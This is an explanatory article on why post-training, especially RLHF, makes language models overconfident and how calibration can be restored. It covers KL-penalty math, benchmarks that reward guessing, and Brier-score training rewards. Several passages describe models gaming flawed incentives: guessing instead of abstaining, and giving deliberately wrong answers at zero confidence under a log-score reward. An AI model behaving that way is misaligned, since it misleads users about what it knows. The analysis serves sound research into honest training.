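Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities less reliable. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains an early example, with reliability diagrams for GPT-4 after pre-training and after post-training. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the charts are mainly of historical interest.

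OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and plotted the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D against how often those options were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 after pre-training and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as large.

GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

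The charts plot each question's four options as separate predictions. Suppose a model's probability for its top option is 20 percentage points too high, and its probabilities for the other three are too low by equal amounts. The average error over the four options is then 10 points. If OpenAI also calculated its error figures over all the options, the error on the answers the model would pick is larger than 0.074.

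The charts also don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training, and they don't cover written answers or confidence stated in words. Other tests from the time gave mixed results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. But GPT-4 was overconfident when it had to state the probabilities of events in words. According to the forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, events it called 20% likely happened 35–40% of the time, and events it called 80% likely happened 60–75% of the time.

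Post-training also had benefits that the charts don't show. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was much better. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained questions from the test.

### Why rewards push probabilities towards certainty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If Q is the base model's distribution and r(y) is the reward for response y, the developer looks for a new distribution π that maximises

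J(π) = average of r(y) over responses from π − β KL(π ‖ Q)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best distribution is

π*(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into J. The objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. Korbak and colleagues compare the result to Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

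Suppose a model cannot tell apart 1,000 questions, each with the possible answers A and B. A is right for 700 of them and B for the other 300. The base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, so it is calibrated. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.1, training multiplies A's probability by e⁷ and B's by e³ before rescaling. The ratio of A to B rises from 2.33 to 127, which raises A's probability to 99.2% even though A is still right for only 70% of the questions.

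| Strength of penalty | Probability of A | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| β = 1 | 77.7% | 61.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 83.9% | 63.5% |
| β = 0.2 | 94.5% | 67.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.2% | 69.7% |
| No penalty | 100% | 70.0% |

The last column shows why the reward favours this change. The base model answers B in 30% of cases, and B is usually wrong. If an answer is required and the only goal is to be right as often as possible, the best policy is always to answer A. But the probabilities then no longer match how often A is right, and the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers rises from 0.611 to 1.46 nats.

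The penalty does little to prevent this because its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from that of pre-training. It averages over what the new model writes, so if the model drops answer B entirely, the penalty is only β × ln(1/0.7), or 0.036 when β is 0.1, while the reward rises by 0.12. Under pre-training, dropping B would make the cross-entropy loss infinite.

Raising the sampling temperature can partly reverse the damage to calibration. At β = 0.1, base probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% for the better of two answers rise to 91.7%, 99.2% and 99.996%. Sampling at a temperature of 5.5 would bring them back to about 61%, 71% and 86%. This may be why a single temperature adjustment let Kadavath and colleagues correct most of the miscalibration in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

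Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, correct responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, because the best policy multiplies each of them by the same factor, exp(1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective makes no reference to the base model when the penalty is removed. A model that always uses one correct wording then gets the same reward as one that uses twenty.

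These formulas describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. They also take the reward as given, and a reward model can favour overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. It also found that models expressed more overconfidence after RLHF than before.

The chat format may contribute too. Instruction-tuned models often begin with words such as "Certainly", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested these models only in the chat format, so their results could not show whether the training or the format caused the miscalibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the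 prompt presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the cross-entropy loss

If maximising rewards causes the problem, fine-tuning with the cross-entropy loss should not cause it. The Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this prediction. *Know When You're Wrong*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Amazon, tested the prediction on seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and common-sense questions.

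For tasks with fixed labels, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct, much as in the P(True) test, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained on the same data. One copy kept the cross-entropy loss (supervised fine-tuning), one used GRPO, and one used DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The table shows averages over the seven tasks. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

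| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the average calibration error fell under both. The researchers attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and an already high confidence. Only the DPO model's AUROC got worse. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so it had little good calibration left to lose. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration much better than the other methods, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the damage.

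The training data also covered the same seven tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Cross-entropy on such questions directly rewards accurate confidence, so the low error may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

The choice of example answers also mattered. Fine-tuning on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%. The researchers therefore recommend a short stage of such fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

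The researchers tested the practical difference with a retrieval system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy.

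In the same study, five post-trained open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families, had average calibration errors from 0.111 to 0.256. All five had their largest error on trivia questions answered from memory, from 0.181 for the larger Qwen3 model to 0.411 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. GLM-4 had an error of 0.315 on these questions but only 0.016 on choosing the endings of passages. A single calibration figure for a post-trained model can therefore be misleading. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger systems may behave differently.

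### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee honest answers either. In fine-tuning, it rewards the model for matching the example answers, regardless of what the model learned before. If the people who wrote the examples always knew the answer, the model could therefore learn to answer when it should abstain, as with birthdays in pre-training.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. The researchers first sorted questions by how reliably the model could answer them. They put each question in ten prompts with different solved examples, and for each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They called a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right,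 and highly known if every greedy answer was right. Two categories in between were for facts the model answered correctly only some of the time.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The researchers stopped some runs when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to the results. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy on test questions.

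A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a set with equal numbers of both, a model that has learned only the known half would be about 40.6% accurate. Learning the unknown half as well would lower accuracy to 36.4%.

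The effect was largest when all the training facts were unknown. In that case, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so their results don't show why the answers became wrong. One explanation is that the model learned to answer without relying on facts it had already learned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates the experiment and interprets the errors as forgetting, in which learning new facts disrupts old ones. The drop in accuracy on highly known facts fits this interpretation but doesn't rule out the first explanation.

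Stopping early or removing unknown facts avoids most of the harm, but neither teaches a model to say "I don't know". Removing every fact the model is unsure of would go too far. A model trained only on highly known facts reached 40.5% accuracy at the early stopping point, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts it sometimes got right.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up after post-training because most tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p. Since some answer always has a probability above zero, abstaining is never optimal.

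Suppose two models know the answers to 60% of the questions on a test. One abstains on the rest and scores 60%. The other guesses on the rest and gets one in ten of those right, so it scores 64% and ranks higher, although 36% of its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and software repair. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally count as right.

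The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A correct answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero, and answering is worthwhile, only if p is above the stated target t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example still averages 0.60 points per question, but the guessing model falls to −0.44.

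Several exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the target. A single model can then adapt to each penalty and do best under all of them, whereas hidden penalties would favor a cautious model in one case and a bolder model in another. Asking the same questions with different targets would also test whether a model abstains at the right times, without requiring it to state a probability.

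### Objections and adoption

The calculation shows what a test rewards, but not that tests cause hallucinations. That also depends on whether developers train or select their models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, but offer no experiment to show it. A developer could also report accuracy and the rate of false answers separately, without changing how the test is scored.

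High penalties require very accurate answer keys. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong. A model that always answers correctly would score 95% under ordinary grading, but only 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points per question with a target of 0.9. A few errors in the key could then decide which of two good models ranks higher.

The scheme is also coarse, since a target of 0.75 doesn't distinguish an answer with a probability of 0.76 from one at 0.99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how serious an error is and that people express doubt in many other ways, such as hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. In a long biography, one wrong date is also a smaller fault than a dozen. They defend the scheme as a practical compromise, because people would find it hard to agree on the right penalty for each use of a model.

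A model can follow a stated target only if it can accurately estimate whether its answer is right. A model with access to a search engine still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

There is little sign that the proposal had changed common practice by late 2026. In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still described calibration as generally unmeasured and said that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. It cites Kalai and colleagues for the second claim rather than a new count of benchmarks. Individual benchmarks or developers may have adopted confidence targets.

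### Rewards with a proper scoring rule

The same incentive to guess arises when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a model also gains from being honest about its confidence. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a number q, its stated probability that the answer is right. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

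R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best stated confidence is q = p. At q = p, the expected reward is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best if it picks the most probable answer and states that answer's true probability. In the example with A and B, the average reward is 0.49 for answering A with 70% confidence, 0.41 for answering A with 99% confidence, and 0.09 for answering B with 30% confidence.

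The Brier score alone would not work as a reward. A model could then give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score. Adding the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness does not work either, even though the logarithmic score is proper. With an honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The model would therefore give deliberately wrong answers whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid this problem, as long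 as the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, which works well in pre-training but not when the score is added to a reward for correctness.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a penalty for diverging from the base model. In one experiment, they used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. In another experiment, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares calibration errors for stated confidence on the type of task used in training and on other datasets.

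| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
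| Mathematics, correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the HotpotQA experiment, the base model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, even though base models are often well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by counting how often the model repeats an answer. Stating a sensible confidence level on request is a separate skill, which this model evidently had not learned in pre-training.

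With the correctness reward alone, accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA added up to 1, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would produce the same figures. The error was therefore lower than the base model's because more answers were correct, not because the stated confidence was more honest. On other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

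The comparison somewhat favours the combined reward, because the model trained only for correctness had never been trained to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to judge its answers. This lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, close to the 0.03 achieved with the combined reward, but the error on other datasets was 0.24 and the method requires running two large models.

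Part of the improvement came from having the model reason about its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this step, the error of the model trained with the combined reward rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 to 113 tokens. The reward mattered much more than the prompt, since adding the same step to the model trained for correctness alone lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

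The combined reward trains the model to state its confidence accurately, but it does not restore the base model's distribution over answers. In the earlier example, a model that answers A every time and states 70% confidence earns the highest possible reward. Someone who sampled 50 answers from this model would get A all 50 times and might conclude that the model was certain.

Calibration on unfamiliar questions also remained poor, with an average error of 0.21 even in the better of the two experiments. Brief supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the calibration error on other datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On some unfamiliar datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA gave incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.
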